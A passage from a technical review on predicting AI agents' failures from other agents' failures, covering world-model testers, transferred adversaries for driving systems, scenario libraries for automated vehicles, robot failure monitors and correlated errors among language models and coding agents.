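4. Estimate the probability that the episode ends at this step, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

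Write d_t for the predicted probability that an episode ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and y_t for the predicted probability that this ending is a failure. The episode's score is

s = Σ_t (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2)…(1 − d_(t−1)) d_t y_t.

Suppose a simulated drive has a 30% chance of ending at a bend, where y is 0.9, and a 70% chance of ending at the finish line, where y is 0.05. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.305. DreamTest averages the scores of several simulated episodes.

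Xu and colleagues tested whether simulating episodes helps by replacing the simulation with a simple classifier that used only the trained network's representation of the initial condition. AUPRC on recorded labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it keeps its balance, whereas the outcome of a drive depends on a long series of actions. Indago's classifier scored 0.213 in DonkeyCar, so training on the extra data was not enough to beat it without simulation.

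Averaging over simulated episodes also helped, since a single one gave an AUPRC of only 0.283 in DonkeyCar. Stopping the simulation halfway reduced the AUPRC to 0.293 in DonkeyCar and 0.115 for the humanoid. The halfway results probably exaggerate the value of a full simulation, because DreamTest had learned to predict failure only from the final steps of logged episodes and now had to predict it from the middle of an episode.

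A world model could in principle separate the physics of a car, which is the same for every version of an agent, from the actions, which change between versions. DreamTest does not take full advantage of this, because it imitates the actions of the versions in the log. Xu and colleagues plan to use the finished agent's real policy instead. The tester would then no longer have to assume that old and new versions fail in the same situations, but would need the world model to be accurate in every situation the finished agent reaches. If the agent had learned to drive faster than any earlier version, the log would contain no examples of how the car behaves at that speed.

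### New failures and repeated ones

Xu and colleagues compared searches by counting only *novel failures*, meaning failures in situations that did not match any recorded failure to four decimal places. In DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by ten DreamTest models found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these repeated recorded failures, leaving 3.8 novel ones. Testing the 50 highest-scoring of 3,000 random tracks found an average of 12.2 novel failures. Biagiola and Tonella's 42 driving failures also came from a genetic algorithm and may also include many repeats.

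A failure counts as novel even if its situation differs only slightly from an old one, so Xu and colleagues also grouped the new failures by the agent's behaviour. The genetic algorithm's new DonkeyCar failures covered an average of 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 for the simple ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can keep a genetic algorithm searching near one known failure, because the situations around it all have high scores.

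With the simple ranking, ten DreamTest models found 6.6 new failures in 50 parking tests, 21.5 in 50 humanoid tests and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. Ten Indago-style classifiers found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4, respectively. Random testing found 0.5 in parking, at most four for the humanoid and fewer than one in DonkeyCar.

### Why the gains were smaller than in 2018

DreamTest's ranking therefore found failures about 13 times as fast as random testing in parking and at least five times as fast for the humanoid. The 2018 speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Much of the difference comes from how often the agents fail. A search can at best find a failure on every test, so the largest possible speed-up for an agent that fails with probability p is 1/p. That is 15 for a humanoid that falls 6.6% of the time, and 110,000 for the median humanoid in the 2018 search.

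The 2018 search was also more selective. It tested the highest-scoring pose out of every 10,000, whereas Xu and colleagues tested 50 of 3,000 situations, or one in 60. It also had far more data, with 150,000 to 200,000 logged episodes for each predictor. The logs that Xu and colleagues used contain 5,000 to 12,000 episodes, with 132 to 836 failures.

AUPRC and AUROC are also poor measures of search speed, because they depend on the whole ranking and a search uses only the top. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, half of its falls start from 0.01% of poses, and a predictor recognises those poses but ranks all the others at random. The predictor's AUROC is 0.75, lower than DreamTest's, and its AUPRC is about 0.02. Yet a search with batches of 10,000 would find a fall in about 35 episodes, almost as fast as with the 2018 predictor.

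Real searches show the same mismatch. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), another bachelor's thesis on Indago's parking log, tested Bayesian neural networks, which use probability distributions in place of fixed weights. Two of them had almost the same AUROC, 0.703 and 0.701, but in short trials the search found 18.2 failures per 50 tests with one and 8.3 with the other. In a longer comparison, the search found 19.1 failures with the better network and 15.0 with Indago's classifier, whose AUROC was 0.697. It found 17.7 with Ramai's decision trees, although their AUROC was much higher, at 0.820. The theses do not separate new failures from repeated ones, so part of these differences may come from how often each search repeated a failure.

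Chance also limits the scores. For the hypothetical humanoid that falls 42% of the time from 16.3% of poses, even a perfect predictor would have an AUPRC of 0.42, because most runs from the risky poses end safely. DreamTest scored 0.198, nearly half of that.

All these studies use their predictors to search for failures, not to estimate a failure rate. DreamTest's scores are unsuitable as failure probabilities because Xu and colleagues trained the network on extra copies of failed episodes. They use only the order of the scores.

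The agents in these studies also fail often enough that a tester doesn't need failures from other agents. Rerunning the 4,547 parking situations produced more than 60 failures of the finished agent, enough to estimate its failure rate on those situations to within about 12%. Individual old failures are less useful for predicting the failures of a much more reliable agent. In the 2018 replay test, they made the median humanoid fall in only about 0.01% of attempts, compared with about 40% in the study by Xu and colleagues.

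## Transfer between differently built agents

A tester may have no earlier versions of an agent to learn from, perhaps because another company built it or because it is a complete redesign. The tester can then learn only from the failures of other agents that do the same job, although those agents may have quite different weaknesses.

### Improving systems and comparable systems

Corso and Kochenderfer tested both situations. Their *learning system* improves from one version to the next, and their *comparable systems* are equally competent but behave differently. A test that makes one comparable system fail may not make any of the others fail, even if their failures have similar causes.

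Besides an initial condition, their tests include a *disturbance* at every step of the episode, such as a sudden movement by a pedestrian. An adversary, itself a reinforcement learning agent, chooses these disturbances to try to make the system fail. It receives a reward of 1 for causing a failure and, in the driving task, a small penalty for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most likely failure. It learns a *value function*, which estimates the total reward it can expect from each possible disturbance in each state. The value function shows how to make one particular system fail, and Corso and Kochenderfer reuse it on the next system.

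Corso and Kochenderfer's first task is a gridworld, a board on which the system moves from square to square towards a reward and fails if it collides with the adversary. For the learning system, they saved ten versions of one agent during a million steps of training. For the comparable systems, they moved the walls and rewards and computed the best policy for each new board. The second task is a car that follows fixed driving rules and must yield to a pedestrian at an intersection, but has a blind spot. To imitate learning, they narrowed the blind spot from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions and kept it pointing in the same direction. The comparable cars had blind spots of various widths and directions. From 30 such cars, they picked nine that differed so much that the best adversary for one did poorly against another.

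### Reusing old adversaries

To combine the old value functions with a new one, Corso and Kochenderfer use an existing algorithm, A2T ("attend, adapt and transfer"):

Q(s) = w₀(s) Q_new(s) + w₁(s) Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) Q_k(s).

Here Q(s) is the list of values for all the disturbances available in state s. Q₁ to Q_k come from the k earlier systems, and the adversary learns Q_new from scratch. The *attention weights* w₀ to w_k add up to 1 and depend on the state. If an old adversary is good at making the car fail when the pedestrian is on the left but not on the right, the algorithm can give it a large weight in the first case and a small one in the second.

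Attention weights cannot help if no old solution works in any state. Suppose the old car had a blind spot on its left and the new one has the same blind spot on its right. The old adversary would always send the pedestrian to the wrong side, but its knowledge would become useful if left and right were swapped. Corso and Kochenderfer therefore add two learned transformations to each old value function, replacing Q_i(s) with

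V_i(Q_i(T_i(s))).

T_i changes the description of the state before it enters the old value function, and V_i changes the list of values it returns. In the example, T_i would swap the pedestrian's position and V_i would swap the values of moving left and moving right. Both are linear and change almost nothing at first, so the adversary starts by trying the old solution as it is.

With improving systems, A2T without the transformations matched an adversary trained from scratch in up to 50% fewer training steps in the gridworld, and in less than a tenth as many steps in some driving tasks. With comparable gridworld systems, it took longer than starting from scratch, but adding the transformations let it use up to 50% fewer steps than starting from scratch.

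*Negative transfer* occurs when knowledge from one task makes learning another harder. In principle, the attention weights prevent it because the adversary can give all the weight to Q_new, but learning to ignore the old solutions also takes training. A simpler method, retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary's network, usually gave the adversary a good start but left it worse in the end than one trained from scratch.

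Adding source systems helped most when the systems were comparable. The adversary's initial advantage then tended to grow with each added system, presumably because it became more likely that one of them resembled the next system. When successive systems improved, the initial advantage shrank as failures became harder to cause.

The tenfold savings in driving come from a favourable case. The new car's blind spot was narrower than the old car's but pointed in the same direction, so wherever the new car could not see a pedestrian, the old car could not either. Corso and Kochenderfer in effect built shared failure modes into the experiment. In the gridworld, the comparable systems had different walls as well as different policies, so some of the difficulty may have come from the walls.

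All these results measure how well the adversary finds failures, not how accurately a tester could estimate a failure rate. Corso and Kochenderfer leave to future work the question of which failure modes each method finds.

A tester can also transfer a single failure instead of a whole value function. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found a collision in a simulator that takes little compute, then searched for a similar one in a detailed simulator. The second search starts near the end of the recorded collision, where only a few steps remain to learn, and works backwards. In three case studies, it took 6% to 44% as many detailed simulation steps as a search from scratch.

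Most of the changes were to the simulator, but in one case the faster version also switched off the part of the car's software that smooths noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position. The source car was therefore a cruder agent than the target. Its collision still reduced the search in the detailed simulator from 44,800 steps to 2,750, but this required 112,000 steps in the faster simulator. If the search fails at five starting points in a row, Koren and Kochenderfer's method discards the recorded collision as an artefact of the faster simulator. This limits the computation spent on false alarms, but doesn't help with failures that occur only in the detailed simulator.

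### Testing one car with scenarios designed on another

Testers of automated vehicles often need a failure rate for a car whose software they cannot inspect. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) designs the tests using a *surrogate model*, a simple driving model that stands in for the car. Each scenario's score is the surrogate's probability of failing in it multiplied by how often the scenario occurs on real roads. Scenarios with high scores form a *library*. The tester draws most tests from the library in proportion to their scores and the rest evenly from all other scenarios, then weights the results by importance sampling.

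The surrogate, which serves as the source agent, is a model of human driving rather than an earlier version of the car. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) uses this model because little data from automated vehicles was publicly available. Feng and colleagues assume that all well-developed vehicles share "generic features", such as keeping a safe distance. They call this assumption mild, but it has to hold in the situations where the vehicles fail.

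Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate has no variance if the car's failure probability is a constant multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario and the car never fails outside the library. This is the product form again, but for single test runs the outcome must also not depend on chance, so the two vehicles must crash in exactly the same scenarios. As they acknowledge, no real surrogate meets this condition, and the difference between the surrogate and the car makes the estimate vary.

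*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles: An Adaptive Framework* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of such a difference by deliberately using a surrogate unlike the car under test. In each scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, and the test counts as a failure if the gap falls below one metre. The scenarios differ only in the distance between the vehicles at the cut-in and the difference in their speeds. Feng and colleagues divided these into 3,420 combinations and used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to work out how often each occurs.

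The table shows how many tests each method needed for a confidence interval extending 20% on either side of the estimate.

| Method | Tests of the car |
|---|---|
| Scenarios as they occur on the road | 190,000 |
| Library from the unlike surrogate | 2,090 |
| Library adapted to the car | 121 |

Even a poor surrogate reduced the number of tests 91-fold, but because it did not match the tested agent, it required 17 times as many tests as it did after adaptation. All three methods eventually estimated the same crash rate. This agreement is a better check than the confidence interval alone, because the on-road tests do not depend on the surrogate.

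Feng and colleagues divide the surrogate's errors into *overweight* scenarios, which are in the library although the car handles them safely, and *underweight* scenarios, which are dangerous for the car but missing from the library. Overweight scenarios waste tests, while underweight ones can distort the estimate. The library in this study contained 342 scenarios, and one test in ten came from the 3,078 outside it. A run of 2,090 tests has only about a 7% chance of including any particular scenario from outside the library, so most testers would miss a crash in that scenario.

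### Adapting the tests to the car

The adaptive method learns where the car differs from the surrogate. Write Δ(x) for the car's failure probability in scenario x minus the surrogate's.

1. Run 50 initial tests, about half from the library and half from outside it.
2. Estimate Δ in the untested scenarios from the results in similar ones.
3. Add the estimate to the surrogate's failure probabilities and build a new library.
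4. Test the scenario that should do most to reduce the variance of the crash rate, and return to step 2.
5. After 50 such tests, use the final library to estimate the crash rate.

Step 2 uses *Gaussian process regression*, a method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It normally assumes that nearby scenarios have similar values, but Δ can jump from 0 to 1 where one vehicle starts to crash and the other doesn't. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that the two vehicles disagree in a scenario, then fit separate regressions for agreement and disagreement. Step 4 favours scenarios that are common on the road, are rarely tested by the current library and may have a large Δ. It also occasionally picks a random scenario that the method would otherwise ignore.

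The initial sample and the adaptation used 100 of the 121 tests, leaving 21 for the estimate itself. Those 21 were enough because the adapted surrogate crashed in almost the same scenarios as the car. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times, the average was again 121 tests, and every repetition needed fewer tests than the unadapted library did.

Much of this success came from the simplicity of the problem. The 100 tests covered nearly 3% of all the scenarios, and both vehicles followed fixed formulas, so one test was enough to show whether the car would crash. A single test would usually miss a crash that happens 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues also say that no search for underweight scenarios is better than random sampling without information about where they are. The adaptation can trace the edge of a dangerous region once a test has landed in or near it, but all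 100 tests may miss an isolated region elsewhere. Feng and colleagues leave scenarios with many variables as an open problem.

Later work adjusts the results instead of the tests. In *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) use *control variates*, quantities that tend to rise and fall with the test results and whose true averages are already known. If the control variates are too high in a sample, the crash estimate is probably off too, and the tester uses a regression to calculate the correction. Yang and colleagues apply this only to the most important variables of each scenario, and report a further speed-up of about 30-fold in overtaking tests. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) extends the approach by grouping scenarios by their number of critical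 variables and fitting a separate regression to each group. Testers can then use the same set of tests for several cars, but the regression cannot correct for a failure mode that none of the tests reached.

Some tests on real vehicles are so expensive that the tester can afford only a handful. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes how to choose a small, fixed set of scenarios that minimizes the largest error in the estimated crash rate across several surrogate models. If the real car behaves like one of the surrogates, the error for the car is no larger than that maximum. A second limit covers a car that differs from all of them, but the tester must know how large the difference is. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) trains a neural network on surrogate models to judge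 which scenarios are similar, and gives an error limit at a stated confidence level. Using several surrogates makes it more likely that one resembles the car, but surrogates based on the same ideas about driving may all miss the same weakness.

### Robot monitors on unfamiliar policies

A *failure monitor* watches a robot while it works and raises an alarm if the task seems likely to fail. Some monitors work only with the policy they were built for. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm when the policy's internal representation of the camera images looks unfamiliar and, at the same time, the actions it proposes become erratic. This monitor needs no examples of failure, but a policy with a different internal representation would need a new one.

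The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses only camera images and the robot's proposed actions. One part estimates from the current images whether the task is going wrong. The other predicts the situation after the proposed actions and estimates the risk there. The monitor raises an alarm if either part does. Liu and colleagues trained both parts on successful and failed episodes, but set the alarm thresholds using only successful ones.

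Liu and colleagues tested whether the monitor works on a policy it was not trained on, using OpenVLA and π0, two neural networks that control a robot arm according to written instructions. OpenVLA produces one action at a time, while π0 produces several at once by a different method. On the ten simulated household tasks of the LIBERO-10 benchmark, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.6% of episodes and π0 in 80.4%. For each transfer, they trained the monitor and set its thresholds on one policy, then applied it unchanged to the other.

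The table gives two scores. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. The *time-weighted* version gives more credit for early alarms, so an alarm halfway through a failed episode counts half. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Policy tested | Monitor trained on | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
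|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | π0 | 0.780 | 0.865 |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 0.746 | 0.818 |
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 0.629 | 0.676 |

The monitor kept almost nine-tenths of its advantage over 0.5 when it moved from OpenVLA to π0, but less than two-thirds in the other direction. OpenVLA fails more often, so its data may have included a wider range of failures. But with only two policies, the difference could have many other causes.

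Liu and colleagues also trained a monitor on seven of the tasks and tested it on the other three, with OpenVLA controlling the robot throughout. Time-weighted accuracy was 0.568, lower than in either transfer between policies, even though they had reset the alarm thresholds using the new tasks. Balanced accuracy was 0.677, almost the same as in the transfer from π0 to OpenVLA. The monitor recognised failures in unfamiliar tasks about as well as it recognised those of an unfamiliar policy, but it raised the alarm later.

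*ActProbe* (2026) reports weaker transfer at an earlier point in the episode. Its monitor was trained on one policy, GR00T, and tested on another, π0.5, a quarter of the way through each episode. AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories. The paper describes this as evidence of a failure signature common to different policies, but 0.58 is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

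*FPC-VLA* (2025) trained a failure monitor on data from Google's robot and then used it to supervise a WidowX arm, which has a different shape, motors and appearance. The monitor answers questions in ordinary language and suggests corrections such as moving a little to the left, so it doesn't depend on the details of either robot's joints. The WidowX arm achieved competitive success rates with this help, but these rates measure the whole system, including the corrections, so they are only indirect evidence that the monitor predicted failures correctly.

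A monitor can become outdated even when the agent it monitors is just a later version of the same policy. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to insert a peg and stack cups, penalising actions that a learned evaluator rated as risky. They define risk as the probability that the task will fail if the current policy continues after the proposed action, so the correct prediction can change whenever the policy does. They therefore treat old predictions as provisional until they have retrained the evaluator on recent episodes. When they stopped retraining it, final success fell from 91% to 83% for the peg and from 93% to 89% for the cups. Success was 82% and 88% with no risk penalty at all, so the outdated evaluator hardly helped. However, stopping the retraining also froze the evaluator's estimates of progress, so outdated risk predictions may not explain the whole drop,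 and each result comes from a single training run.

### Why prediction is easier during an episode

A monitor has information that a tester choosing an initial condition lacks. Römer and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on chance events and the actions the policy happens to choose. Many of these are already known by the middle of an episode.

Suppose a robot always starts from the same position and drops a cup in 5% of episodes. A predictor that uses only the initial condition has to give every episode the same risk, so its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose also that the cup is visibly tilted halfway through 6% of episodes, and that 80% of those end in a drop. A monitor that checks for the tilt then has an AUROC of about 0.97 for the same robot.

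The same difference makes monitors easier to transfer. Write s for the state of the robot and its surroundings halfway through an episode. The failure probability of agent θ from initial condition x is

f\*(x, θ) = Σ_s P(θ reaches s from x) × P(θ fails from s).

A predictor that uses only x has to estimate both factors, and the first can differ greatly between policies, since one may tilt the cup often and another almost never. The monitor doesn't need the first factor because it observes the state the robot has reached. The second factor also varies, since some policies recover better than others, but a cup about to fall looks much the same under any policy.

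But the robot has to run the episode before the monitor can detect the tilt, so the tester cannot use a monitor to choose initial conditions in advance. Good transfer between monitors is therefore weak evidence that the continuation approach would work between the same policies.

The robots in these studies also failed far more often than the agents that motivated that approach. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a monitor trained and tested on π0 raised false alarms in three of 90 successful episodes. At that rate, a robot that failed once in 100,000 episodes would set off about 3,300 false alarms for every real failure.

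### What the agents had in common

The table compares what the source and target agents shared in the main experiments.

| Source and target | In common | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one gridworld agent | Board, network design and training run | Amount of training |
| Agents on different boards | Rules of the game and method of computing the policy | Walls and rewards |
| Cars with different blind spots | Road, pedestrian and driving rules | Direction and width of the blind spot |
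| Surrogate and tested car | Cut-in scenarios and traffic | Driving formula |
| OpenVLA and π0 | Tasks and simulator | Network design and way of producing actions |

Similar design did not guarantee similar failures. Two cars with the same driving rules on the same road can have different blind spots, so one may detect a pedestrian who is hidden from the other. The surrogate and the tested car used different driving formulas, yet the surrogate's library still made most of the tests unnecessary.

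Physics probably explains part of that saving. A car that is closing on a slower vehicle at 15 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs a gap of 28 metres to match its speed without hitting it. If the other vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead and doesn't accelerate, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, whatever formula controls the car. Failures like this should transfer to any car with similar brakes, but they reveal the least about a particular design, much like the impossible starting poses that Uesato and colleagues excluded from their humanoid tests. A failure caused by a blind spot reveals a flaw in the design, but the tester can predict it from another car's failures only if that car has a similar flaw.

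Differently designed agents could have the same flaws because they trained on the same data. This could not have happened with Corso and Kochenderfer's cars or the vehicles in the cut-in tests, which followed fixed rules. OpenVLA and π0 presumably both learned from demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks, and may have picked up some of the same weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did not vary the training data, so the monitor's transfer could equally have come from the shared tasks and the visible signs of failure.

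## Shared errors among language models

Companies train language models on much of the same text from the internet, so these models are useful for studying flaws that differently designed systems share. Many are now also trained with reinforcement learning and work as agents, for example by writing and running code. Public leaderboards record how dozens or hundreds of models did on the same questions, so someone testing a new model can look at many failures of other models. The evidence on shared errors is mostly observational, because researchers compare models that companies have released and can't vary the training data while keeping everything else fixed.

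### How far errors overlap

*FinGREAT* (2026) tests how well language models classify financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two most accurate proprietary models in the test, each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of these errors were on the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three (35 × 35 / 483). When one model failed, the other failed 77% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the first succeeded. Ambiguous passages may explain part of the overlap, but only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models tested, so at least 25 of the 27 were classified correctly by at least one other model.

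Larger studies have mostly looked at which wrong answers models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would match 12.7% of the time on the first leaderboard and 33% on the second, but on average they matched 42% and 60% of the time. This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which is what a tester most needs to know.

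Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also covers questions only one model gets wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each answer, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two real models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that κ was higher for more accurate models.

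A shared origin has only a modest effect on how similar language models' errors are. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other, and that a shared architecture added 7.6 points on the first. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mix of easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on harder ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.65 with extreme values given less weight, and errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family.

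Similar writing style may predict shared errors better than a shared developer does. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models write by how well a compression program shortens their answers when it processes them together. They then compared the models' errors on ten other benchmarks against a baseline that accounts for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that most models tend to give. Agreement above this baseline averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Since even the least similar pairs exceeded the baseline, a tester could learn something from models of quite different origin.

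Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. But this trend is little evidence of how well weaker models predict the failures of a stronger one. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. If the models most like the target fail about as rarely as it does, they provide few failures for training a predictor.

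Faulty questions could produce part of the trend. If 2% of questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, they can make up 40% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 95%, but at most 4% for a model that scores 50%. Two strong models would then share many recorded errors that were not real failures. Faulty questions were not the main cause among the small models that made numerical estimates, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions and removing them changed the average error by about 5%.

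### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Two models may fail on the same question because they share a blind spot or because the question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard results with a baseline, related to the Rasch model, that gives each question its own difficulty. They subtracted the baseline's predictions from the results and measured the correlation in what remained. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause.

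The measured correlation also depends on which models are in the data. When Jo and colleagues fitted their statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors looked unrelated, but the correlation between them reappeared as they added other companies' models. If all the models in a data set share a weakness, the errors it causes look like the result of hard questions.

This is a serious problem for anyone studying whether the industry's models are too alike, but less so for a tester. The continuation approach relies on the shared difficulty that Jo and colleagues remove. The cause of that difficulty matters mainly when the target is unlike the models in the data, because it may then have different blind spots.

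### Predicting the failures of a held-out model

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, directly test whether other models' failures predict a coding agent's failures. Seven models each tried the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified once, and 28% of the runs failed. Shi and Assunção scored each problem by the share of 16 other models that had failed on it. Among runs of at least 20 steps, this score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92.

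They meant this as a warning about monitors that read a coding agent's work in progress. Such monitors scored only about 0.62 and did not measurably improve on predictions from the problem's difficulty and the model's identity. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism, reporting that a score based only on how often an agent fails at a task could reach an AUROC of 0.945 across all runs but cannot tell a failed run from a successful run of the same task. That is a defect in a monitor, but a tester choosing which tasks to run only needs to know which ones an agent is likely to fail.

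*FailureScope* (2026) left out each of 17 models in turn and predicted its failures from the others. Predictions based on the nearest other model had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. A related method that used several neighbours scored between 0.947 and 1.000 on six leading commercial models, but 0.51 on Yi-34B, an older open model. The paper attributes the weak results to gaps in the benchmark data for older models.

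A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended the Rasch model by treating an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold. They tested it on new combinations of known language models and known scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that used only the share of other agents that had solved each task.

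Most of that improvement would not help someone testing a single agent. The Rasch model ranks tasks by difficulty in the same order for every agent, and that order is nearly the same as the baseline's. The higher score must therefore come mainly from estimating which agents are stronger, which helps when the test compares runs by different agents. Ge and colleagues also say that their method cannot handle an entirely new model or scaffold.

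*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.937 for a similar model with one ability value per agent and one difficulty value per task. That figure comes from the same results used to fit the model, so it does not test how well the model predicts new results.

### Predicting failures on new tasks

These predictors need other models' results on the same task. For a new task, the tester must either run the older models on it or estimate its difficulty from a description. Running the older models takes a lot of computation if the search scores 10,000 situations for every one it tests.

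An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a task before the system tries it. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, with test questions both similar to and different from the training data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes what each task demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), a language model uses 18 sets of scoring rules to rate each question from 0 to 5 on demands such as logical or spatial reasoning. An assessor uses these ratings to predict success, including on new tasks and benchmarks. Both approaches hold out questions or tasks and assume the tester already has results from the model under test.

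Ge and colleagues measured how much prediction accuracy falls on new tasks. They had a language model rate each coding task on 15 properties, using the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution, and combined the ratings with a numerical summary of the text. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.84. Ratings based only on the problem description gave 0.79, which is a fairer guide to situations where nobody has written a solution. When they held out a whole benchmark, the best scores were 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and 0.74 for GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs run faster.

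| What was held out | Source | AUROC | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | Shi and Assunção | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| One of 17 models at a time | *FailureScope* | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| New combinations of known models and scaffolds | Ge and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Ge and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | Ge and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| All of GSO | Ge and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.64 |

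The baselines in the first row and the last three use only the model's or agent's overall failure rate, while those in the second and third rows use other models' or agents' results on the same items. None of these tests involved training only on older models and then predicting the failures of newer ones.

### Why common errors say little about rare ones

Failures are common in these benchmarks. When 28% of runs fail, even a perfect search can find failures only 3.5 times as fast as random testing. In the data of Shi and Assunção, 45% of the failures were on 64 problems that none of the seven models solved. Those problems were beyond the models' abilities, whereas a rare failure happens on a kind of task that the model usually handles well.

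A benchmark is also not a random sample of what users ask for, so a model's error rate on it is not the failure rate p. Importance sampling can convert one into the other only if the tester knows how often each kind of task occurs in real use.

Shi and Assunção found a few failures that weaker models do not predict. They analysed two Llama models of different sizes that had each tried 522 coding problems at least four times. Differences in problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated runs for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better at particular problems. But on about 15 of the 522 problems, the weaker model repeatedly did better than the stronger one. Such problems hardly affect an AUROC when failures are common, but an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks could fail only on problems like these.

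*ProbeAgent* (2026) examines shared failure modes more directly. It collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 combinations of models and scaffolds and grouped them by specific cause. Related combinations had more failure modes in common, as the continuation approach assumes. But in an analysis of 961 failures, the largest group contained only 11, so a predictor would have few examples of each mode even with failures from many agents.

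The errors of an old and a new model can be highly correlated on average even when the new model has a failure mode that the old one lacks. Suppose both models fail on the same 5% of questions, and the new one also fails on another 0.01% where the old one succeeds. The correlation between their errors is 0.999, but the old model's results don't help predict the additional failures.

Using more source models does not make average correlations more informative. Suppose two old models and a new one each fail on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. The new model might fail only on questions that exactly one old model failed, so that at least one old model shares each of its failures. The same correlations could also occur if half of the new model's failures were on questions that both old models answered correctly.

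Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. In his data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The count is small, but it suggests that current models all fail on the same problems more often than the pairwise correlations imply.

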